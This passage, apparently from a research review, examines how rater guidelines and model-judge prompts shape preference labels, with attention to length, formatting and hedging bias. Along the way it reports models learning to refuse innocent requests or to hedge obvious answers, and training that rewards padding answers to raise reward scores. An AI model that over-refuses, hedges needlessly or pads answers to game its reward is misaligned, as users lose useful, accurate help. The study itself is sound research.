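| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Tentative wording against none | 48% |

Judging from the spread of lengths in the data, an answer one standard deviation longer is roughly three times as long. Voters cared slightly more about tripling an answer's length than about correcting its last few faults, but they cared much more about serious errors than about length. Wu and Aji's experts showed a similar pattern. Tentative wording hurt an answer little, at least compared with the effect of length.

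These estimates weaken the objection but don't rule it out. An answer three times as long as its rival may be more complete without being more accurate, and nobody scored completeness. The model judge also makes mistakes. When a second judge rescored a sample, the two put about 81% of answers in the same broad band of low, medium or high accuracy. Random mistakes would make voters seem to care less about accuracy than they do.

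Another check is to compare the adjusted rankings with tests of ability. If style control removed mostly bias, models' positions should match their test results more closely afterwards. Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index, the ranking adjusted for formatting 0.70, and the ranking adjusted for formatting, length and language 0.64. The differences are small enough to be chance, so there is no sign that style control brings the ranking closer to ability. This doesn't show that the raw ranking is right, because benchmarks of hard problems measure little of what makes an everyday answer clear and useful.

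A randomized trial would be better evidence than either. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned to run some, but no arena seems to have published one, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still asking for one in September 2026. The nearest substitute is the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Its raters slightly disliked the added cues on average, but they probably read more carefully than Arena voters do.

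The effect of formatting would be easy to test on a live site. Software could strip the headings and bold type from a random half of the answers without changing the words, and researchers could compare the votes for the two halves. Length is harder to test, because shortening an answer may remove useful content.

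## What labelling guidelines tell raters to put first

Visitors to Arena can vote by any standard they like, but paid raters usually have written guidelines. A developer can rewrite these guidelines far more easily than it can find better raters or give raters more time. The wording of the guidelines matters most when one answer is more accurate and the other is more complete, clearer or better laid out.

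### Helpfulness first in training, truth first in testing

At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues told the InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness.

Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in evaluation because these are "what we really care about". They didn't use this rule in training because raters who put harmlessness first will often prefer an answer that turns down a risky request, and the model will learn to refuse. Some products need more refusals than others, so the researchers wanted refusals to be adjustable after training, but they left that problem for later. They also worried that the model would start refusing innocent requests.

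This argument applies better to harmlessness than to truthfulness. Putting truthfulness first might produce a model that says "I don't know" too often, but an invented fact is wrong in every product.

Suppose one answer is thorough but includes an invented detail, and the other is less detailed but accurate. Under the training rule, the rater picks the thorough one, and training makes such answers more common. Raters in the final evaluation then mark the model down for them. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 comes from that evaluation, so the change of rule is unlikely to have inflated it.

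The two rules probably gave the same label for most pairs. In the PRIMEAPE data, Mikhailov and colleagues found that raters preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion in only 10.2% of comparisons. If that held for InstructGPT, the order of the criteria could have changed at most about one label in ten, though conflicts may have been more common because its answers came from weaker models. A small effect of order would help explain why InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 even though truthfulness came second in training. But a reward model learns whether thoroughness can make up for a mistake from the few labels that depend on the order.

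As an exception to the evaluation rule, raters should choose the more helpful answer if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law or lending. For borderline cases, they should ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Their choice can then reflect their own taste in length, tone or layout.

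The evaluation guidelines include "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" among their examples of helpful behaviour, along with not repeating information from the question. The rater still has to decide what counts as overly long. The paper reproduces this wording only for the evaluation, so readers can't tell from it whether raters saw the same warning when they labelled the training data.

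### An instruction to reward doubt

InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Its answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately, because of unknowns that included the cannonball's size, weight and density. The answer mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were partly to blame. They had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge, and raters may have rewarded hedging even when the answer was obvious. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a line in the guidelines can override the dislike of hedged answers that people showed in other studies, even on questions where that dislike is reasonable.

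The evaluation guidelines limit this kind of humility in one case. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should correct the premise rather than reply that it isn't totally clear.

### Measuring length without rewarding it

NVIDIA has published detailed guidelines with its HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters in the United States scored single answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They first took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. *HelpSteer2* (2024) kept the five scores, each from 0 to 4, and added a pass-or-fail judgment of safety.

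The verbosity score measures an answer's length relative to what the user requested. An answer gets the top score whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", and a wrong answer can count as perfectly succinct. Raters can therefore record length separately from the quality scores.

One worked example in the *HelpSteer2* guidelines rewards brevity. The user supplies a paragraph about a pop song and asks, "Yes or No", whether it contains any religious comments. One answer is "No" and the other is a full sentence saying the same thing. Both get 4 for correctness and coherence, but "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and the sentence gets 3.

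Separate scores also let developers subtract length later. For a benchmark of reward models, the *HelpSteer2* researchers combined the five scores predicted by one of their models like this:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

The formula gives "No" 7.6 points and the sentence 6.7, using the ratings in the example. Without the verbosity term, the scores would be 7.6 and 7.5, so almost all of the shorter answer's lead comes from the deduction for length. The researchers searched for the weights that did best on the benchmark, so the negative weight on verbosity is evidence of what suited that test. Raters were not told to mark long answers down.

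The *HelpSteer2* guidelines handle uncertainty better than Hosking and colleagues' form, which only let raters mark an error as present or absent. A rater who can't verify a key claim can record low confidence in the correctness score. The guidelines also tell raters to score an answer that declines for lack of internet access above one that makes up facts.

Raters get no rule for combining the scores. The helpfulness score also serves as the overall score, and its five levels describe how well the answer gives the user what they wanted. Those descriptions don't specify how many points to deduct for a factual error.

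### Formatting as grounds for a strong preference

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gave raters an order of priority. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons, and raters had to consider the following, in this order:

1. overall helpfulness
2. correctness and completeness
3. coherence and clarity, including formatting
4. length
5. complexity of language

The guidelines tell raters that length should usually have no direct effect on their choice. Raters should penalize irrelevant detail as a lack of clarity and missing information as a lack of completeness. If two answers are otherwise tied, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one. This is not quite consistent with an earlier passage, which lets raters break a tie by length but doesn't specify whether to prefer the shorter or longer answer.

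Formatting has a higher place. Raters should generally prefer an answer that is more readable because of its paragraphs, lists or tables. They also record how strong their preference is, and formatting can justify any of the three levels:

| Preference | Grounds in formatting or clarity | Grounds in content |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | Minor differences | Answers about equally appropriate |
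| Better | Both answers correct, but one significantly clearer or better formatted | One answer misleading or partly off the instructions, the other completely wrong |
| Much better | Major differences in readability and formatting | One answer entirely correct, the other with a major mistake |

A badly laid-out answer can therefore lose by as much as one with a major factual mistake, although correctness ranks above formatting when the two conflict. "Much better" also requires a gap of at least two points out of five in overall helpfulness. An answer two points below a perfect one is only "partially helpful" and misses the user's goal in some way. Poor layout would rarely make a correct answer that much less helpful, so a rater who follows both rules should seldom choose "much better" for formatting alone, but one who reads only the list of grounds for that label might choose it often.

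How strongly raters prefer an answer can affect training. Wang and colleagues trained some reward models to write an assessment of two answers and then predict the raters' preference on a six-point scale. The penalty was larger the further the prediction was from the raters' label. If raters call a well-formatted answer "much better" and the model predicts "slightly better", the prediction is two steps off, and the penalty trains the model to predict a stronger preference.

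When judging accuracy, raters have to weigh the effect of mistakes, not just count them. The guidelines give the example of a user asking who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other names England but gets the date and city right. The first is better despite having more errors, because the user asked about the winner. When a question has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the response that acknowledges this.

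### From no criteria to explicit warnings

Published guidelines use several kinds of wording, and a single document can contain more than one:

| Wording | Example | What happens to surface cues |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | Anthropic's 2022 data | Raters decide whether length or layout makes an answer more helpful |
| Unranked list | *HelpSteer2*; Mikhailov and colleagues | Raters score accuracy separately, but weigh it as they like in the overall score |
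| Ranked list | InstructGPT; Wang and colleagues | A cue should count for less than the criteria above it |
| Tie-break rule | Wang and colleagues: prefer the shorter answer | Length counts against an answer, but only if the rater sees no other difference |
| Explicit warning | InstructGPT's evaluation: avoid overly long answers | Length counts against an answer once the rater finds it excessive |

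Guidelines that mostly leave the criteria to raters, as in Coyne's Anthropic example, can't discourage or require a preference for length. If raters like long answers, the labels will accurately reflect that. This helps a developer who wants to know what people like, but it is a drawback for one who wants accurate answers.

In the most recent of these schemes, Mikhailov and colleagues describe the overall score without ranking the other four criteria. For one of the four, naturalness, raters judge which answer is more human-like. This makes style a criterion in its own right, so a rater who prefers the warmer answer for naturalness is following the instructions.

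The guidelines also differ in how firmly they ask for fact-checking. Mikhailov and colleagues included it as a step to be done when needed. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to search the web but banned AI tools. The published excerpt from InstructGPT's evaluation guidelines asks raters to reward accurate information but doesn't tell them to look anything up.

Wang and colleagues also had raters skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This keeps raters from judging matters beyond their competence, but the labels then contain little information about how to weigh errors in the fields where errors do the most harm.

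### The same two answers under four guidelines

In the earlier example, someone asks why their bread did not rise. The short answer says that the yeast was probably dead and explains how to test it in warm water. The long answer gives the same advice under clear headings and adds three other possible causes: a cold kitchen, too much salt and too little time. It also calls yeast a bacterium, but yeast is a fungus.

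A careful rater who noticed the mistake could reach these labels:

| Guidelines | Long answer with the mistake | Long answer with the mistake corrected |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | Long answer | Long answer |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Short answer, unless the long one is much more helpful | Long answer, unless it rambles |
| *HelpSteer2* | No rule for choosing; the long answer gets at most 2 out of 4 for correctness | No rule for choosing; the long answer gets a higher verbosity score |
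| Wang and colleagues | Short answer slightly better, if their overall scores are equal | Long answer slightly better or better |

The training rule puts helpfulness first, which favours the long answer because it gives more causes. In the final evaluation, accuracy comes first, but the exception could apply because baking is not a high-stakes field and the mistake is small. The label then depends on whether three more causes make the answer "much" more helpful, and two conscientious raters could disagree about that.

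A *HelpSteer2* rater scores each answer instead of comparing answers, so anyone who wants a preference label has to derive it from the scores, for example by choosing the answer with the higher helpfulness score. A factual mistake limits an answer's correctness score, because even the second-highest level allows no misleading information. The rater decides how much the mistake should lower the helpfulness score.

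Wang and colleagues' guidelines are the most specific, but they don't settle which answer should win either. The rater has to consider the effect of the mistake, and what kind of organism yeast is hardly matters to someone who wants their next loaf to rise. If the long answer therefore gets a higher overall score, it should win. If the overall scores are equal, the short answer should win because the rater compares accuracy before considering the headings.

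Now suppose the two answers have the same wording, but only one has headings. Wang and colleagues' raters should prefer the one with headings if the headings make it easier to read. The InstructGPT excerpt recommends clear language but doesn't mention layout, so its raters would have to decide by which answer they would rather receive.

A rater who doesn't know that yeast is a fungus, and doesn't check, will label the pair using the second column of the table instead of the first. Every rule in that column that gives a label allows the long answer to win. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues caught roughly a fifth of the factual errors in answers written without a tone instruction. At that rate, moving truthfulness to the top of the list could change the label in only about one in five of the pairs where it should. Guidelines that put accuracy first need raters with the time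 and knowledge to find the errors.

### What raters do with the same wording

Wang and colleagues required raters to briefly justify each choice, which gives some indication of what the raters considered. About 49% of the justifications contained a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and about 50% contained one related to coherence, a category that includes formatting. About 31% contained a word related to length, although length should usually have had no direct effect on the choice.

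This is weak evidence that raters ignored the rule. The list of length words includes "detailed", "comprehensive" and "thorough", which can also describe a complete answer. Some mentions may come from raters who broke a tie in favour of the shorter answer, as the guidelines told them to. The count also doesn't separate praise for length from complaints about it.

Words about length appeared more often in justifications for programming answers (38%) than for general ones (31%). Wang and colleagues attribute this to an extra instruction for programming tasks, which told raters to check whether the code had enough explanatory comments. They may well be right, but the programming raters were also software engineers, judged different prompts and longer answers, and wrote slightly longer justifications. Any of these differences could have raised the figure.

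Raters can also use the same scale differently. Those who judged general, scientific and programming answers mostly called one answer "better", while those who judged answers in languages other than English gave many more slight preferences. Scale AI recruited the first group, and a company called Translated recruited the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between answers. But the programming prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones and still drew strong preferences, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

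PRIMEAPE reports an even larger contrast. Raters working in French called 95.1% of pairs a tie on naturalness, compared with 2.5% for raters working in Hindi. Both groups had the same criteria and translations of the same 20 instructions. Some of the difference may be real, because models might write uniformly natural French and uneven Hindi. The two small groups of raters may also have differed on when to call a tie.

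High agreement doesn't prove that raters followed the guidelines. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they had collected three to five labels for each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and removed pairs where even those were far apart. This makes the dataset cleaner but removes many of the cases that would show where the guidelines' wording was unclear. All 19 InstructGPT raters surveyed said the instructions had made their task clear, yet the raters on that project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

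Comparing datasets therefore can't show what effect a particular phrase has. If *HelpSteer2* labels favour longer answers less than Anthropic's do, the reason could be the guidelines, the training course, the prompts or the newer models that wrote the answers. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect labels and models. To isolate a phrase's effect, researchers have to change the wording while keeping the raters and answers the same.

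### What companies disclose

Most of the guidelines that outsiders can read in detail belong to research datasets or to models that are now several years old. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that OpenAI discloses few details and that the available information concerns the initial stages. It quotes an instruction sheet that has raters first tag the user's request, for example as unclear or as asking for a moral judgment. Cox's reporting on Project Lily describes some of OpenAI's newer instructions, which include a warm, natural style among their aims.

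In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) traced OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards. They treat collecting preference labels as a kind of survey, because developers select people, ask them questions and combine the answers, and also as a kind of content moderation, because the instructions help determine what a model may produce. They conclude that current practice falls short as a survey on basic points, such as whether the questions measure what they are meant to and which population the raters represent. They find that companies disclose too little for outsiders to assess whose values and judgments a released model reflects.

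*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) uses ten questions to examine the public documents behind six families of models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. All the developers aim for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely specify which takes priority when these aims conflict. Chalkidis found the basic design of the rating task mostly well documented, but found much less information on how companies choose and train raters. In more recent documents, the companies don't disclose how they collected human feedback.

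Outsiders can measure the length of a commercial model's answers, but they can't trace the cause without the labelling guidelines. Raters may have followed instructions to reward detail, had no instructions about length, or ignored a warning about it. Rewording the guidelines could fix the first two problems. If raters are ignoring a warning, the developer probably needs to change how it trains, pays or checks them.

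## Overall scores, separate criteria and the wording of the question

Only a few experiments have changed raters' instructions while keeping the answers the same. No published experiment seems to have measured whether new wording makes human raters respond less to an answer's length or confidence. The closest evidence comes from researchers who gave raters a list of errors, asked for several scores instead of one, or rephrased the question.

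### Giving raters a list of errors

In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues had two groups of crowdworkers judge the same 900 texts, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using "whatever criteria you think are important". The other group first checked each text for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusals, and then gave it an overall score.

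For almost every kind of error, the correlation with the overall score was higher in the group that had checked for errors. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that people give a quality more weight once the task has drawn their attention to it.

Some of the increase probably occurred because the same people supplied both the error marks and the second set of overall scores. If only one rater thinks a product description goes off topic, that rater will mark an error and also give a low score, so the two will match even if the checklist had no influence on the score. Error marks from a third group would have allowed a fairer comparison.

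The models' average scores provide no evidence that the checklist made raters give more weight to accuracy in particular. Raters scored Falcon 40B slightly above MPT 30B without the checklist (3.79 to 3.76) and below it with the checklist (3.66 to 3.77). They had marked fewer errors of eight kinds in MPT's texts but more factual errors (5.6% of texts, against 4.2%), so extra weight on facts would have helped Falcon. The gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and in the later experiment on tone the checklist left the order of the models essentially unchanged.

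### How little a factual error costs

Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of error lowered the scores of raters who had no checklist. They used lasso regression, which estimates all the effects together and sets the weakest to zero. Refusals lowered scores the most, while false statements and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. Four kinds of error had estimated effects of zero, but they were also the rarest, so there was little data on them.

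Lasso regression shrinks the estimated effects of rare errors most. Raters marked refusals in about 2% of texts and factual errors in about 6%, so this shrinkage can't explain why factual errors had the smaller effect. The estimates also changed little when the researchers left out one kind of error at a time.

Many raters who gave only an overall score would not have noticed a false claim, because they weren't told to look anything up. The low weight therefore doesn't mean that they knowingly forgave false statements. The error marks came from crowdworkers too, and in the experiment on tone such raters caught only about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary answers.

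Unreliable marks make the estimated effect of an error on the overall score too small, because some texts counted as correct are wrong. If crowdworkers miss errors at that rate but never mark a correct text as wrong, the estimate is about a sixth too low. If half of their marks are mistaken, it is about two thirds too low, so the true effect could be much larger than estimated. Whatever the reason for the low weight, an overall score from raters like these carries little information about accuracy.

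### Length in the accuracy score

The obvious remedy is to ask about accuracy separately, which Wu and Aji tried with the answers in which they had planted errors. Raters compared the answers on accuracy (factual correctness and logical consistency), helpfulness (relevance and depth) and language (clarity, grammar and tone), and could call a tie on each.

The correct answers came in two lengths, which makes it possible to see whether length affects the accuracy score. Neither version contains an error, so a careful rater should call them equally accurate, and each should have an expected win rate of 50%. The Elo ratings give these expected win rates for the longer version:

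| Judge | Overall score | Accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 67% | 63% | 59% |
| Experts | 68% | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 56% | 90% |

GPT-4's preference for the longer answer nearly disappeared when it scored accuracy but remained when it scored helpfulness, where extra detail can be a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. Human raters favoured the longer answer about as much in their accuracy scores as in their overall scores. Training on the human accuracy scores would therefore still reward length.

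The human figures are rough, particularly for the experts, who judged few comparisons. But crowdworkers were also poor at separating true answers from false ones when they scored accuracy. Short answers with major errors had a rating of 955 and correct short answers 963, which implies that crowdworkers would call the correct answer more accurate only 51% of the time. In the heading to their discussion of these results, Wu and Aji urged readers to stop using crowdsourced annotators.

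For GPT-4, it also mattered whether the questions came together. Wu and Aji tried one prompt covering all three qualities and a separate prompt for each. The table gives the expected win rate of a short correct answer against a long answer with errors:

| The long answer has | Overall score | Accuracy, in a prompt with the other two | Accuracy, in its own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minor error | 14% | 39% | 55% |
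| About three minor errors | 35% | 63% | 72% |
| About three major errors | 79% | 88% | 89% |

Most of the improvement came from asking about accuracy at all, and asking about it in a separate prompt improved the results further. Wu and Aji suspect that judgments of different qualities influence each other when a judge makes them together. Even when asked about accuracy separately, GPT-4 did little better than chance if the long answer had a single minor error.

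Human raters answered all three questions on one screen, so their task resembled GPT-4's combined prompt. Scoring accuracy alone, which none of them did, might have helped a little. But the combined prompt considerably improved GPT-4's judgments, so the shared screen is unlikely to be the main reason crowdworkers did so badly. More likely, most of them hadn't found the errors, and a separate accuracy score can't reflect errors a rater hasn't noticed.

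### The halo effect

Raters who haven't checked the facts still have to give an accuracy score, and they may base it on their general impression of the answer. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Someone who likes an answer because it is full and well organized may also assume it is accurate.

The mismatched answers that Hosking and colleagues inserted to catch inattentive raters provide some evidence for this. Each was the same model's answer to a different request. A guide to pruning roses is irrelevant to someone who wants to clean an oven, but it can still be correct. Raters rightly marked the mismatched answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. They did not mark them as more repetitive.

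The instructions had warned against this mistake: raters had to judge factual accuracy "regardless of what the request said". The published instructions, which are from the later version of the task, also explain that correct but irrelevant information should pass the accuracy and self-contradiction criteria.

Some raters may have misunderstood the task. If the request concerns one kettle and the answer describes another, a rater might call the stated capacity false because it is wrong for the first kettle. That doesn't explain the extra self-contradictions raters reported, since they can judge those from the answer alone. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression influenced the raters, which would explain both kinds of reported error. A good first impression could also make raters miss errors, which would help explain why raters told to look facts up still missed most errors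 in confidently worded answers.

An instruction to read carefully may be no more effective. De Langis and colleagues asked participants to read both answers "carefully", but participants rested the mouse on only about 55% of the words for long enough to count as reading. The true share was higher, because readers pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the", but participants often decided before reaching the end. The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of each answer, which would check whether raters had read them.

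Model judges can show a halo effect too. When GPT-4 was asked to judge only language in Wu and Aji's study, its ratings imply that it would prefer a long correct answer to a long answer with major factual errors 92% of the time, although both were in good English. The language criterion included coherence, and GPT-4 may have found it incoherent to recommend ten cups of coffee for stress, though that is mainly a fault in the advice.

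Hosking and colleagues propose more precise instructions, more examples and trained, knowledgeable raters, but they didn't test these. Coyne recommends having different people score different qualities. A rater's view of an answer's helpfulness then can't directly affect its accuracy score, but the person scoring accuracy still sees how long the answer is and how confident it sounds.

### Training raters or rewording the question

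The most direct test of a reworded question used a driving game, with no written answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short routes across a grid and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each move subtracted a point, a coin added a point, and reaching the destination added 50. Participants learned the rules first, so the researchers could calculate how good each route was.

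A route can be better because it has earned more points so far, or because the driver made better decisions. A driver who stops to collect coins may be ahead on points, while one who heads straight for the destination is about to earn 50. An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume that they judge in a particular way, and most assume that they go by points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people judge in the way the algorithm assumed:

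| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards judging by points | Shift towards judging by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's result on the chosen measure | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Trained people to use the measure | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Gave the same training, then switched to a new game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reworded the question only | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

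The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by points, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage them to judge by decisions, they asked which path "reflects better decision-making".

Training worked better than rewording. The training included a worked example and practice with feedback, which probably made the standard clearer than a single phrase could. But the trained groups also saw a reworded question, so their results reflect both changes.

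People who had learned to judge decisions in the driving game didn't apply that training to a new spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a second set of rules tired the participants. Untrained people already tended to judge by decisions, which also left less room for improvement.

A reworded question can also have an unintended effect. In one version of the game, tunnels carried the vehicle to random places. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people judge by both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. The wording didn't significantly increase judgments of that kind, but it made people judge more by the quality of the decisions.

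Training people to judge by points made their choices fit that standard more closely, but an algorithm that learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor performance to a technical limit on what the algorithm could learn from comparisons of points.

Each group had nine or ten people, so a few unusual participants could affect any of the results for training and rewording. The statistical tests also compared individual choices, and choices by the same person tend to be similar, so the results are probably less certain than they look.

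It is unclear how far the findings apply to chatbot answers, because no rule sets the value of a heading or an extra paragraph the way the game's rules set the exact value of a coin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect that people would find it difficult to apply measures like theirs to a language model's answers. A similar course for raters might have them choose between a long answer with a planted error and a short correct one, then reveal the error, which would at least teach them how often they miss such errors.

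### Rewording the text that people rate

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect stable preferences. People may have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording makes prominent. The researchers asked 15 people to rate, from 1 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer certain requests. There were two pairs of requests, and each pair expressed the same request in different words. In one pair, the first version was a question about how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app. The second was from someone studying penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its security flaws.

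The new wording changed the average rating by 17.7 points across the two pairs, but only one change was statistically significant. The survey also found that about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because either those two people moved across nearly the whole scale or almost everyone else moved by just under 15 points.

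The survey also provides little evidence about labelling guidelines, because the researchers reworded the requests that people were rating. They did change the question in one other item, from "How much do you like this answer?" to "How much do you prefer this response?", but report no separate result for it.

Their analysis of PluriHarms, an existing dataset of harm ratings, is more informative. About 90 people had rated both versions of the request about finding weaknesses in an app. For 22% of them, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3) because the changes cancelled out. For a second pair of requests, about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Only the reactor pair would noticeably bias training data, since most of the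 people who changed their ratings moved in the same direction.

Ratings can also vary when the text is the same. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A test of new guidelines therefore has to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation in ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5% to 8% of the items twice to measure that variation.

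Giving a rater the same item twice can't reveal whether raters understand a criterion in the same way, because each can apply their own meaning consistently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. If the first wants a full explanation and the third wants a single instruction, they will disagree about length even though they follow the same guideline. Guidelines therefore have to define each criterion as well as name it.

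### Instructions for model judges

A model judge's instructions are its prompt. A developer can rewrite the prompt in minutes and rerun the judge on thousands of answers, so direct comparisons of different instructions are much more common for model judges than for human raters.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had Llama 3.1 70B score answers under six sets of instructions. They then trained a smaller model on the resulting labels with DPO and measured its average score on five benchmarks:

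| Instructions for the judge | Average after training |
|---|---|
| Score one answer at a time, no guidelines | 43.5 |
| Score two answers together and explain | 41.8 |
| Score two answers together, no guidelines | 41.5 |
| Score two answers together with general guidelines | 41.3 |
| Score two answers together with general guidelines and explain | 41.2 |
| Score two answers together with detailed guidelines and explain | 40.3 |

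The smaller model scored 34.0 before this training, so all six sets of labels helped. Labels made with the simplest instructions helped most. General guidelines gave almost the same result, and detailed ones, which a language model had written for each kind of task, gave a slightly worse one. He and colleagues suggest that a checklist narrows what the judge considers.

The result doesn't show that simple instructions reduce bias, because He and colleagues didn't measure length or formatting bias in this comparison. Three of the benchmarks also use model judges, and these benchmarks account for about four fifths of the gap between the simplest and most detailed instructions. If simple instructions let the first judge reward length or formatting, and the benchmark judges reward them too, the trained model's answers would score well for those features rather than for their quality.

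Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured both. The study tested nine ways of reducing bias on five model judges, all from 2024 or 2025. To isolate the effect of formatting, Soumik used pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with features such as headings and lists. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted answer minus the share in which it chose the plain one. Under a minimal prompt, the score ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

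People also prefer formatted answers, but apparently less strongly than most of the judges do. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

One of the nine methods was a list of criteria. The judge scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5 and then gave a verdict. Another method made the judge reason step by step before its verdict. Soumik tried both on about 200 pairs in which the worse answer has superficially attractive features. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer:

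| Model judge | Minimal prompt | Five criteria | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 71.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 58.5% | 70.5% |

Naming criteria gave no clear benefit and may have harmed Llama's judgments, possibly because the verdict didn't have to follow from the criterion scores. A judge could score all five criteria and still choose the answer that looked better. The completeness and depth criteria may also have given judges a reason to prefer longer answers. Reasoning helped Claude a lot, but the other gains are small enough to be chance.

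Step-by-step reasoning also reduced the formatting bias of some judges, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding the criteria to the reasoning and running the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, raised Claude's bias to 0.73. The same method produced Claude's best agreement with human votes on another benchmark, 69.5% compared with 58.0% under the minimal prompt, so a judge can agree with people more often and still have a stronger bias towards formatting.

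Length bias was harder to correct. Soumik had a model expand answers to almost three times their length without adding facts. Llama and both Gemini models tended to prefer the padded version, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. No method reduced length bias for every judge. An instruction to avoid long answers could reduce Llama's bias but strengthen Claude's preference for short ones.

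These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that model judges given a list of points to look for did not reward length itself. This may be because the lists differ in content. A judge scoring "completeness" has to decide what a complete answer would include, while a list of required points specifies that in advance, so a short answer that covers every point can get full marks. Someone who knows the right answer has to write such a list, which is practical for an exam but much harder for the open-ended requests people send to chatbots.

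Soumik recommends either removing formatting differences before judging or telling the judge to ignore them. Removing them is more reliable, because neither the judge nor a human rater can reward headings that aren't there.

### A direct test with human raters

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would randomly assign raters to different guidelines and show every group the same pairs of answers. One group might get no rule about length, another might be warned against padding, and a third might be told that accuracy comes first. In some pairs, the answers would differ only in length or in how confidently they were worded, while other pairs would contain planted errors.

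The test would also need pairs where the longer answer is better. Otherwise, a warning that made raters choose the shorter answer every time would look like a success. Likewise, confident answers should be right in some pairs and wrong in others.

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time under ordinary guidelines and 55% under guidelines with a warning. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,500 judgments per group, or somewhat more judgments if each person judged many pairs. Mikhailov and colleagues' pay rate implies $5 per pair, so two groups would cost about $15,000.

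## How training turns a slight preference for length into long answers

Better guidelines might cut the share of comparisons that the longer answer wins from 60% to 55%, but even 55% is enough to produce much longer answers after training. The reward model learns from the labels that longer answers tend to win, and it may exaggerate the pattern. Preference training then shifts the language model toward answers that score highly, and adding words is one of the easiest ways to raise the score.

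### The best policy under a drift penalty

The symbol β (beta) stands for the weight on the drift penalty, and a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. Researchers call the model in training the policy. The policy that gets the best balance of reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard result to study what happens when developers remove one bias from a reward model.

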